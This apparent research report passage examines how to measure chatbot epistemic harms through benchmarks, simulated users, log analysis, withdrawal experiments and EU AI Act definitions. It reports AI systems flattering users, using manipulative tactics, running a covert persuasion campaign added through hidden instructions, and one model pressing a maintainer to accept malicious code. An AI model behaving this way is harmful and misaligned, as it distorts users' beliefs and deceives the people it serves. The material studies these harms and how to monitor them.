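Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions that let developers and outsiders compare models. They are much quicker than experiments and appear at first to cover manipulation thoroughly. Prandi and colleagues had a language model sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They then worked out which of the Code's main risks each group of questions bears on. They linked 88.2% of the questions to harmful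 manipulation and 0.8% to cyberattacks, and concluded that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping.

| What the questions test | Number |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Handling images, sound or other media | 9,502 |
| Misalignment with human intentions | 813 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |

Only the questions in the last row, a third of 1% of the total, are about manipulation or persuasion. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in which any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues point out this weakness. A model's answer to a question about contract law doesn't show whether the model manipulates people or how good it would be at it.

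More specialised tests exist, such as MakeMePay, an OpenAI test in which an AI tries to talk another AI into handing over money. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) describes the evaluation of harmful manipulation as still in its early stages. He regards safety benchmarks as a "propensity filter" for identifying models with dangerous tendencies, and recommends using them alongside other methods, including tests by human experts. That seems fair, since a test on another AI with imaginary money provides little evidence of how a person, such as a pensioner, would behave.

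A newer paper, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), grades 18 models on the Code's four main risks. Its manipulation score combines eleven tests. A model fails some of them if it writes political propaganda or agrees to persuade people on behalf of an unethical cause. Others examine the model's own attitudes, such as how favorably it rates autocratic leaders or whether it endorses limits on human rights. Another attributes a famous quotation to the wrong author and checks whether the model accepts the error.

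DarkBench is the test closest to everyday use. It checks for behaviour that ordinary users encounter: flattery, promotion of the developer's own products and attempts to keep the user talking. Scores were poor, ranging from 46 out of 100 for Anthropic's models to 9 for Mistral's in the dashboard's worst-case view.

None of the eleven tests measures an effect on people. A model could refuse every request for propaganda, express unobjectionable opinions and correct every misquotation, yet still give half a million people a mistaken view of a vaccine through slightly one-sided summaries. The test scores are evidence of how a model tends to behave, and some are evidence only of its willingness to help a propagandist.

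Emmerson and colleagues also reworded the prompts, partly because models may have memorised the published versions, and had a person judge whether each new version still tested the same harm. Across all risks, 83% did, compared with 67% for manipulation. When a model had paraphrased the manipulation prompts, only half did. The manipulation figures rest on only 24 prompts, but the difference makes sense because manipulation often depends on wording and context, while a request for malware can be reworded without changing the harm. In a small survey of people who tried the dashboard, 20 of 21 said they understood what the scores represented, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent.

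### Simulated users

Testers could have a second model play the user instead of recruiting people. Vanschoren suggests simulated chats as part of a cheap first screen for manipulation, and several tests of sycophancy already use them. The results are valid only if simulated users react as real users do.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined 1,777 real conversations from WildChat in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. It compared the user's actual next message with one written by a model. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time after challenges and endorsements alike.

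The user simulator responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a false claim, the simulator objected 58% of the time, while real users objected 12% of the time. In one conversation, a real user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole. After the assistant agreed, the real user repeated the argument, but the simulator, playing that user, explained why it fails.

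A simulated user who corrects mistakes is a serious fault in a test of sycophancy, because the harm arises when a chatbot endorses a mistake and the user goes on believing it. The correction steers the conversation back to the facts, so the delusional spirals that Moore and colleagues found in real logs would rarely start. Huang adds that such a simulator pushes back mainly when the model is wrong. It therefore tests fact-checking and provides little evidence of whether the model can hold a correct position against a user who disagrees.

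Two other simulators, based on Anthropic's Claude models, distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as much as people did, but they pushed back far too often, after as many as half of the challenges. Showing the GPT simulator examples of real replies didn't make it more sensitive to disagreement. Telling it to use only knowledge that the user had shown did help, though it still disputed challenges it judged to be wrong. Language models did all the labelling in this study, so the exact percentages are less certain than the contrast between simulators and people.

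Studies of practical tasks have found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people and reports that the simulators were too cooperative, showed no realistic frustration and gave uniformly more positive feedback than people did. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied retail customer-service tasks with people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They found that simulated users were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American English and Indian English. A developer that tested only with simulated users would therefore know least about some groups that safety research already tends to neglect.

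Simulated users can change how manipulative a model appears. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced participants with a model, manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of responses with explicit steering and 22.3% without it, more than twice the rates with real people. They think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently in conversation. The researchers could also prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would read the output, which may account for some of the increase.

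A better simulator would fix some of this, but even one that wrote exactly what a person would write next couldn't show what she would still believe a month later, or whether she had stopped asking her sister for advice.

### The ethical limit

Experiments with real people avoid these problems, but researchers are not allowed to seriously harm someone to find out whether a model can. Akbulut and colleagues consider causing real harm in an experiment indefensible, so they invented the funds, supplements and charities, and no participant lost savings or took a pill. Afterwards, participants watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a quiz about it.

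These precautions are right, but they limit what the experiments can show. A participant who gives up part of a bonus for a fictional sleeping tablet shows something about how easily she is persuaded, but a regulator may want to know whether a chatbot could talk someone out of taking insulin. Experiments with small stakes can't show whether people would be more careful when the stakes are high, or so frightened that they are easier to persuade.

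The limit also affects who can take part in a study and for how long. No ethics committee would approve an attempt to produce another case like Eugene Torres's, or a study that left a group of children dependent on a companion chatbot for a year. Researchers should also correct any false belief straight after the conversation, which means they can't observe how long it would have lasted. Evidence of the gravest harms will therefore have to come from people already using the models.

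Akbulut and colleagues defend small-stakes experiments by arguing that minor harm to individuals may add up to major harm to a society. That is a good reason to measure small effects, but the smaller the effect, the more participants are needed to detect it.

### Early warning signs

The best defence of tests before release is that they can look for precursors of the harm in what the model writes, such as flattery or manipulative tactics, without measuring the harm itself. Akbulut and colleagues make a version of this case, arguing that a model's behaviour is what testers can reliably observe before release, and that manipulation wrongs people whether or not it succeeds.

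Precursors are also easy to measure. A tester needs only about 50 responses from each model to distinguish one that uses manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its responses from one that uses them in 8.8%, assuming the responses are marked reliably. Measuring precursors would work well for some harms. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, and a simple comparison with the previous version would probably have exposed the change. The result would also have been relevant to harm, because experiments by Cheng and colleagues show directly that agreeable answers make people surer that they are in the right.

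Manipulation is a harder case. Akbulut and colleagues mainly found that the number of manipulative tactics a model uses doesn't reliably indicate how much people will change their minds. Training a model to avoid all eight tactics would end a wrongful practice, but people might change their minds just as much. In the persuasion experiments, the most effective method was making many factual claims, which isn't one of the eight tactics.

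Of these harms, dependence is the hardest to detect from a model's output. A complete, correct solution to an equation saves an engineer ten minutes, but the same solution deprives a pupil of practice. Testers can check whether a product meant for schools gives hints or answers, but to judge a general-purpose model's response they would have to know who was asking and why.

Some causes of harm also appear only after the tests are over. Velez and colleagues ran their covert campaign by adding a paragraph to the assistant's instructions. Any company that builds a product on someone else's model can add such a paragraph after the model has been tested. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of conversations, so a tester who read 100 of them would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one mention, but a single passing mention would look innocent. Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits of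 chatbots' responses, which could detect a shift in the answers to the same prompts. The auditors would have to keep testing the finished product.

A precursor is most useful when an experiment has already shown how much harm goes with it, as the trial by Kirk and colleagues did for friendliness and attachment. A developer could now score a new model for friendliness without recruiting participants. But researchers would have to repeat the trial periodically, because people who have grown up with friendly chatbots may respond to them differently.

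## Measuring slow effects after release

Once a company has released a model, millions of people use it for months in their ordinary lives, which tests before release can't imitate. Observing the effects of this use is called post-market monitoring, and in principle it suits harms that build up slowly. In practice, the company can see what its users type but not what they believe, and outside researchers who can ask people about their beliefs have no access to the conversations.

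### Conversation logs

The cheapest method is to have a language model label stored conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The paper is about people whose beliefs about reality become inaccurate, whose value judgements stop reflecting what they actually value, or whose actions go against their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the paper measures only the potential for these outcomes, which it calls "disempowerment potential".

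A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. The table shows approximate rates, most of them from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for | Meaning of "severe" | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
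| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Distorted beliefs mostly involved Claude agreeing with what the user already thought, often about another person's thoughts or feelings, and rarely involved outright fabrication.

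The model also graded circumstances that might make harm more likely. About 1 conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis, and 1 in 2,500 showed severe dependence on the AI. Disempowerment potential was more common in these conversations.

When people checked a sample of the grades, over 95% were within one level of the grades they gave themselves. Agreement within one level is too loose a standard for counting severe cases. About 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations were graded as severe for distorted beliefs. If 600 of those should have been graded moderate, the true rate would be less than half the reported one, yet all 600 grades would still be within one level. Sharma, McCain and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

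Anthropic keeps most conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise also occurred within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain all of it.

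But the rise may not mean that Claude was doing more harm. Users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different users may have started to give ratings. Better models also attract fewer complaints about basic failures. Suppose that 5 of every 100 rated conversations are disempowering and 50 are complaints about basic failures. If those complaints halve, the share of rated conversations that are disempowering rises from 5% to 6.7%, even though there are still only five of them.

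Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to the average conversation. Ratings were below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement, often with regret. But people who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversation favourably, so a company that relied on complaints would miss the clearest cases of epistemic harm.

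### What a rate leaves out

Even a low rate produces large numbers. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, Sharma, McCain and colleagues calculate:

100,000,000 × 0.076% = 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs

By the same calculation, about 1.7 million a day would have mild potential. These are numbers of conversations, not people. If the severe cases fell at random, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have a 32% chance of at least one. If they all came from the same small group of users, most people would never have one, but each member of that group might have hundreds. The study assessed each conversation separately, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

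The rate also doesn't measure harm in people's lives. A man whose chatbot agrees that his colleagues are spying on him may have been certain of it already, or his wife may talk him out of it that evening. To measure the chatbot's effect on him, researchers would need to know what he would have believed without it, which they can't learn from a transcript.

In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a person had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. In 0.018%, they found signs that a person had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message drafted by Claude and regretting it. They think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. That seems right, although the grading model could also have counted a joke or a work of fiction as a real case.

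Log analysis works least well for the most diffuse harms. It would probably classify the slightly one-sided vaccine summaries in the earlier example as mild, or not detect them at all.

### Holding a feature back

A company can find out what a new feature does, such as a better memory or a friendlier tone, by giving it to most users and randomly withholding it from the rest. It can compare the two groups for as long as it withholds the feature. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update was a short experiment of this kind, but to find an epistemic harm, a company would have to survey or test both groups, preferably for months.

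*Generative AI in Action* (2026) shows why the choice of outcome matters. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, randomly gave some customer-service staff access to an AI assistant. Not everyone with access used it, so the researchers had to adjust the result:

effect of using it = effect of being offered it ÷ extra share of people who use it

Using the assistant cut the share of dissatisfied customers by 5.4 percentage points, from 35%. But there was almost no change in how many customers came back within three days, so satisfaction scores alone would have made the assistant look more useful than it was. The researchers conclude that it improved the service without necessarily solving more problems.

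The main advantage of such experiments is their size. If a company withheld a feature from a million users and 2% of them answered a survey, it could compare those 20,000 people with 20,000 who had the feature. That is enough, by the earlier formula, to detect an effect of 0.028 standard deviations, which is smaller than the effect of the eight-week covert campaign. People who answer surveys may not be typical, but few academic teams could afford a sample that large.

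Comparing users who have a feature with users who don't fails for harms that spread from person to person. If a feature makes millions of people write more alike, users without it will still read what those people write. Both groups may then change by similar amounts, and the comparison will show little or no effect. Users who lack the feature can also get it from a rival company's chatbot.

### Following the same people

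A panel is a group of people whom researchers survey or observe repeatedly. It can show whether a trend comes from people changing or from different people arriving. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, used logs to follow about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. Among users as a whole, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of tasks, and requests to generate text doubled from 6% to 12%. These overall figures don't show whether individual users were learning to use the chatbot for harder things or the mix of users was changing.

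Individual users hardly changed. Most of the trend came from new users, who behaved differently from earlier ones. The study measured only broad features such as topic and sentence length, so people's beliefs could have changed even if their habits didn't. But its results are a good reason not to interpret the rise in disempowerment potential as a change in individual Claude users.

Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat, the public collection of conversations, contains too many expert users and much automated use. That weakens the evidence on falling diversity that Qiu and colleagues drew from an earlier version of WildChat.

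Panel studies lose participants over time, and people rarely drop out at random. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) kept people in its analysis after they stopped using chatbots, recording their use as zero. They made up 108 of the 439 people who answered the follow-up survey, and without them the study would have covered only people who still wanted a chatbot. It found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less human contact, but a panel study alone can't rule out that the unhappiness came first.

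### Indicators for a whole population

Some harms may be visible only in society as a whole. Researchers could track them by asking a new random sample of people the same questions every year. This would capture effects that spread between people, because it doesn't require separating users from non-users.

One possible measure is how well people perform without AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who had used AI and then lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. A yearly test without AI should therefore record how soon people give up as well as how many answers they get right.

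Researchers can sometimes use existing records to measure slow effects. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses public records of competitive programmers to compare cohorts from before and after the releases of the coding assistant Copilot in June 2021 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Such a study doesn't need an AI company's permission. But competitive programmers are unlike most people, and later cohorts may differ from earlier ones for reasons unrelated to AI.

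Diversity of opinion is also measurable. A simple index is the chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers to a question:

diversity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where each *p* is the share of people who give one of the answers. If three answers have shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, the index is 0.66. If the shares become 60%, 25% and 15%, it falls to 0.56. The fall could be homogenisation, or people could simply be learning which answer is correct, so the index is easier to interpret on questions of taste or value, or alongside a measure of accuracy.

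The main weakness of any population indicator is that changes in it are hard to attribute. If scores on the yearly test fell, AI would be one possible cause, along with school budgets, the aftermath of the pandemic and social media.

### The missing comparison group

Comparing heavy users with light users may not isolate AI's effect, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Hicke and Tomlinson found that people who became heavy users already behaved differently in their earliest conversations. The gaps between heavy and light users were about ten times larger than the changes in any individual's behaviour over the study period. If heavy users turn out to be worse at spotting errors, they may always have been worse, or they may have more demanding jobs that leave them less time to check.

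People who don't use AI are a better comparison in theory, but they are becoming rarer. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, though the share is probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Once 95% of a country uses AI, the remaining 5% will be unusual in many other ways. They will also read news, letters and schoolbooks that other people wrote with AI, so it will affect them too.

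Staggered access can provide a temporary comparison group. Suppose that an education ministry gives schools a chatbot in an order drawn by lot. Between January and July, average scores on an unaided test fall from 70 to 66 in the schools that have it and from 70 to 69 in those still waiting. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(66 − 70) − (69 − 70) = −3 points

When a lottery decides which schools get a chatbot first, comparing the change in their test scores with the change at schools still waiting removes the effect of anything that affected all the schools, such as a harder test. But the comparison ends when the last school gets the chatbot, so any harm that takes longer to appear will go unnoticed. The estimated fall in questions on Stack Overflow comes from a similar comparison without a lottery, using regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted.

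Outages also let researchers study these effects, because they interrupt everyone's use for reasons unrelated to the users. They usually last for hours, long enough to see whether people can finish their work but probably too short for beliefs to change. Researchers can instead ask people to stop for longer. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a diary study of how knowledge workers experienced going without language models. Diaries are a good way to learn what people miss, but researchers need a randomised experiment to measure how stopping changes them.

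### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services for 14 days in one randomly assigned group and for one day in the other.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and people in it met others in person more often. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. The effect was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts but unrelated to how much time they spent on ChatGPT each day.

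The experiment measured well-being and social life, not beliefs, but it gives some support to the idea that chatbots displace other sources of advice. When the researchers asked people in the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to friends, family or colleagues for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. These answers are direct but anecdotal evidence that AI may replace conversations like the one with the sister in the earlier example.

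Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), perhaps because they stood to earn a smaller bonus, but adjusting for this gave similar results. About a fifth of those who finished in the two-week group had used AI when they weren't supposed to. To take part, people had to say they would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who depended on it most.

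Withdrawal experiments also miss damage that persists after people stop using AI. Suppose three years of AI use has reduced people's ability to spot errors by 0.3 standard deviations, and two weeks without AI restores a tenth of the loss. A two-week experiment would detect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations and miss the other 0.27, because both groups would still have that loss. The method is therefore better suited to habits, such as whom people ask for advice, than to skills that take years to decay or recover.

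### Who can see what

The best data would combine a person's chatbot logs with tests of what she knows and believes. Few researchers have both. *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025) gave participants parts of a standard intelligence test before and after four weeks of exercises with or without ChatGPT, but did not record what they asked it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues had the conversations but no tests. Velez and colleagues had logs and weekly surveys because they built their own chatbot service. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) links how people converse with AI to how well they later work alone.

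Privacy is the main obstacle to studying a company's real users this way. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and linking those conversations to a survey means identifying whose they are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists privacy among the main difficulties of tracking use, along with a lack of infrastructure for sharing results and a lack of tools for learning about the effects of use from usage data.

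Companies also decide what to publish. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Stanford researcher Anka Reuel complains that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real conversations.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) describes three ways to get usage data to outsiders: users can donate it, companies can publish reports, or companies can share the data directly. Donation allowed Moore and colleagues to read whole conversations, in some cases tens of thousands of messages from one person over several months. They found that after a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. But donors volunteer, so they may not be typical users.

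Anthropic tried direct sharing in spring 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations with Claude. The teams were free to publish results that embarrassed the company, which could object only on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy. The Stanford team found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of copying it, which is relevant to dependence.

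The teams never saw the conversations themselves. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and Anthropic gave the teams the totals and descriptions of common patterns. A badly worded question could therefore produce misleading results that nobody could check against the originals. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the company removed the answers to one of Oxford's questions for this reason. It also warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. Each study drew its own sample of conversations, and the programme has not yet supported research that follows people over time, which is needed to measure slow harms.

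European law may soon give researchers another way to measure these effects. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, with extra duties from January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study certain risks to society, such as those to elections and public health. Other researchers will have a right to publicly accessible data on the service. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and it is not yet clear whether it also covers ordinary chat, where most of the harms in question would occur.

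### A minimal monitoring design

The following design combines the methods above and is not an existing scheme. It assumes that a company is about to release a major change, such as a new model or a warmer personality, and that independent researchers run the surveys.

| Element | Design |
|---|---|
| People | 20,000 randomly invited users who agree to take part, with half chosen at random to get the change six months late |
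| Baseline | All tests and surveys once before the change, plus three months of earlier logs |
| Outcomes | Accuracy and confidence on factual questions, with "I don't know" allowed; errors spotted in a document without AI; other sources consulted in the past week |
| Logs | Rates of severe and moderate cases per person, calculated on the company's servers and linked to survey answers under a code |
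| Interval | One, three and six months after the change |
| Wider check | The same tests every year for a fresh random sample of the public, including non-users |

If a fifth of participants drop out and baseline scores explain half the variation in later scores, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 0.022 standard deviations. The company and the researchers could agree on a threshold of 0.05 standard deviations before they see any results. On a question that splits the public evenly, a harmful shift of that size would move about 2% of people from one side to the other, or 2 million out of 100 million users.

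If the measured harm exceeded 0.05 on any outcome, the company would have to pause or modify the change, then test it again. If the whole margin of error lay below 0.05, the company could go ahead. Any other result would require more participants or another round of tests. This rule prevents a small, inconclusive study from counting as proof of safety. The 0.05 threshold is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and a regulator might reasonably choose a lower one for a chatbot aimed at children.

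Averages can hide severe harm to a few people, so severe cases in the logs need a separate threshold. For example, it could require the company to investigate if severe cases were 50% more common among people with the change than among those without it. Researchers should count the people affected as well as the conversations, since one user in crisis could produce hundreds of flagged conversations.

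After six months every user has the change, so only the yearly sample can be used to detect slower effects. The sample can't show that AI caused them, but a fall in unaided skill or diversity of opinion would be a reason to run a longer withdrawal experiment or to delay the next change for some users by a year instead of six months.

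## Whether the EU AI Act counts epistemic harms as systemic risk

The EU's AI Act requires companies that put the most advanced general-purpose AI models on the market to assess and reduce "systemic risk". Large-scale deliberate manipulation fairly clearly meets the Act's definition. Sycophancy, dependence and homogenisation may meet it too, but the current rules don't list them, and the case for including them depends on how a few disputed words are interpreted.

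### The definition, phrase by phrase

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have "a significant impact on the Union market" because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

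Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it can do at least as much as the best general-purpose models so far. The standard therefore rises whenever somebody releases a more capable model. The European Commission confirms in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) that the level is not fixed.

The "Union market" is the EU's single market, which seems out of place in a definition that also covers fundamental rights. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, suggest that the phrase may come from the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise the rules of that market. On a narrow reading, only economic effects would count, so people ceasing to think for themselves would matter only if it had such effects. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading, arguing that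 the single market is created by law and that fundamental rights are part of its design, so serious damage to those rights is also an impact on the market. They admit that the wording doesn't settle the question, and would like legislators to delete the phrase.

Even the narrow reading would cover some epistemic harms. It is an economic problem if programmers can no longer find faults in AI-written code, or if twenty firms reject the same applicants because the firms' models share a mistake. Hacker and colleagues similarly argue that discrimination is an economic problem because it stops employers from matching workers to the right jobs. The economic effect of a person's false belief about their sister would be harder to find.

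The words "reasonably foreseeable" help the case for including slow harms, because a harm can count before any damage occurs. The Act's general definition of "risk" combines the probability of harm with its severity. Diffuse harms are unusual in being likely but minor for each person, so a provider that looked only at individual users would find almost nothing. The reference to "society as a whole" suggests that the provider should add the effects together.

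The value chain runs from the model to the products that other companies build on it. Sycophancy can easily spread along this chain, since a flattering model will tend to produce flattering tutors, companions and customer-service assistants unless the companies that build them correct the flattery. Hacker and colleagues call this vertical spread, as opposed to horizontal spread from one user to another. Homogenisation involves both. Firms that build on the same model inherit the same errors, which fits the definition. But when a journalist repeats a chatbot's mistaken answer and readers pick it up from the article, the error spreads outside the value chain.

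Recital 110, one of the introductory passages that help lawyers interpret the Act, gives examples of systemic risks that include negative effects on democratic processes, the spread of false content and the facilitation of disinformation. The list is explicitly not exhaustive, and according to the recital, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. However, most of its other examples are acute hazards, such as major accidents, weapons and an event that sets off a chain reaction across a city.

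### Which models are in the class

A separate provision determines which providers have to look for the risks covered by the definition. In the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, consolidated in July 2026, a model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. One is to have high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if training the model took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) calculations. The Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. It bases this decision on criteria that include the model's size, autonomy and number of users.

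A provider can argue that its model crossed the threshold without being among the most advanced. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider bears the burden of proof and can't cite safety measures as a reason to leave the systemic-risk class. A company therefore couldn't avoid its duties by showing that it had stopped its chatbot from flattering users, although doing so would count towards fulfilling them.

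The "equivalent impact" route could matter for companion chatbots. If a model years behind the best had ten million users who talked to it every night, the Commission might designate it because of its impact. Its provider would then have to assess systemic risks, but Article 3(65) ties these to high-impact capabilities, which the model doesn't have. The provider could argue that its model, by definition, couldn't pose the risks it had to assess. The Commission's answers to common questions avoid this problem by describing systemic risks as large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with "an equivalent impact". This sensibly reconciles the two provisions, though it stretches the wording of the definition.

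### How the Code of Practice sorts risks

The Act leaves much of the detail to the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which providers can sign as a way of showing that they comply. In Appendix 1 of its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four "specified" risks that signatories must always treat as systemic:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
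- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

For anything else, signatories list the risks their models might pose, analyse them and decide which are systemic. The list must draw on five types of risk from Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must also draw on the examples given under these types, which include public mental health, freedom of expression and information, democratic processes, concentration of power, and false or radicalising content. Signatories may still conclude that a given risk isn't systemic.

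To reach that conclusion, they look at the nature of the risk. Three characteristics are essential, and these repeat the three conditions of Article 3(65). Six more are "contributing" characteristics:

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities
- it grows with the model's reach
- it can materialise rapidly ("high velocity")
- it can trigger other risks or chain reactions
- it is difficult or impossible to reverse
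- a few actors or events can cause a disproportionate effect

Slow harms lack high velocity almost by definition. Because speed is only a contributing characteristic, this counts against them without excluding them.

Providers also consider the possible sources of risk listed in the Code, including a model's capabilities to manipulate, persuade or deceive, its tendency to hallucinate or obscure where information came from, its number of users and the vulnerability of the social environment. Sycophancy is not on the list, although the Code came out less than three months after OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o. The list isn't exhaustive, so a provider could add sycophancy.

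### What counts as harmful manipulation

Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as a risk from enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting on large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". They give particular weight to long conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect.

"Strategic" seems to require someone who uses the model with the goal of getting people to believe or do a particular thing. That could be a propagandist, a government or the company that runs the chatbot. It could arguably be the model itself, if it pursues a goal of its own, as in the AI Security Institute's example of a model that tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

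"Distortion" doesn't require a falsehood, because the list of methods includes persuasion as well as deception. In the study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, GPT-4o misled people about conspiracy theories with true but selective facts. A campaign that did the same to a whole electorate would fit the definition, while one that gave voters good reasons and a fair account of the other side presumably wouldn't. Applying the Code therefore involves the known difficulty of telling manipulation from legitimate influence.

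The definition requires manipulation to target a large population or high-stakes decision-makers, which excludes some serious wrongs. It would not cover a swindler who uses a chatbot to manipulate one pensioner and empty her account, though it might cover him if he used the chatbot to write to a million pensioners. The covert campaign that Velez and colleagues ran as an experiment would meet every part of the definition if a real company ran it on its users, because it had a goal, could reach a large population and relied on people not noticing.

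The Code's definition is narrower than that of El-Sayed and colleagues because it requires a goal. A flattering chatbot that makes users more certain of what they already think may well be manipulative by El-Sayed's definition, but it doesn't promote any particular belief. For example, it will agree with a tenant that her landlord has overcharged her, and with the landlord that he hasn't.

On the ordinary meaning of its words, the definition does not cover sycophancy, which would have to qualify as a systemic risk on some other basis. There is an argument for stretching it. A company that knows its chatbot flatters people, and keeps it that way because flattered customers come back, does have a strategy, and that strategy affects a large population that mostly doesn't notice. Samwald and colleagues also include a recital under which signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its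 purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. But the company's strategy is to keep customers. The distorted beliefs are a side effect, and the company would gain just as much if people came back for some other reason.

### Four harms compared

The table applies the definition and the Code's characteristics to four kinds of harm. The entries are interpretations, and a provider's lawyers would contest several of them.

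| Test | Deliberate manipulation | Sycophancy | Dependence | Homogenisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Arguable, but the Code specifies the risk | Doubtful | Likely for delegated judgement, doubtful for attachment | Evidence points both ways |
| Significant impact on the Union market | Yes, through democracy and rights | Yes, through reach and mental health | Yes, through reach and lost skills | Yes, through reach and shared errors |
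| Spreads across the value chain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| High velocity | Possible | Possible after an update | No | No |
| Triggers other risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hard to reverse | Often not | Varies | Possibly | Possibly |
| Few causes, large effect | Yes | Yes, one company's training | Partly | Yes, a few models |
| Way into the category | Specified risk | Public mental health, false content | Public mental health, society as a whole | Democratic processes, society as a whole |

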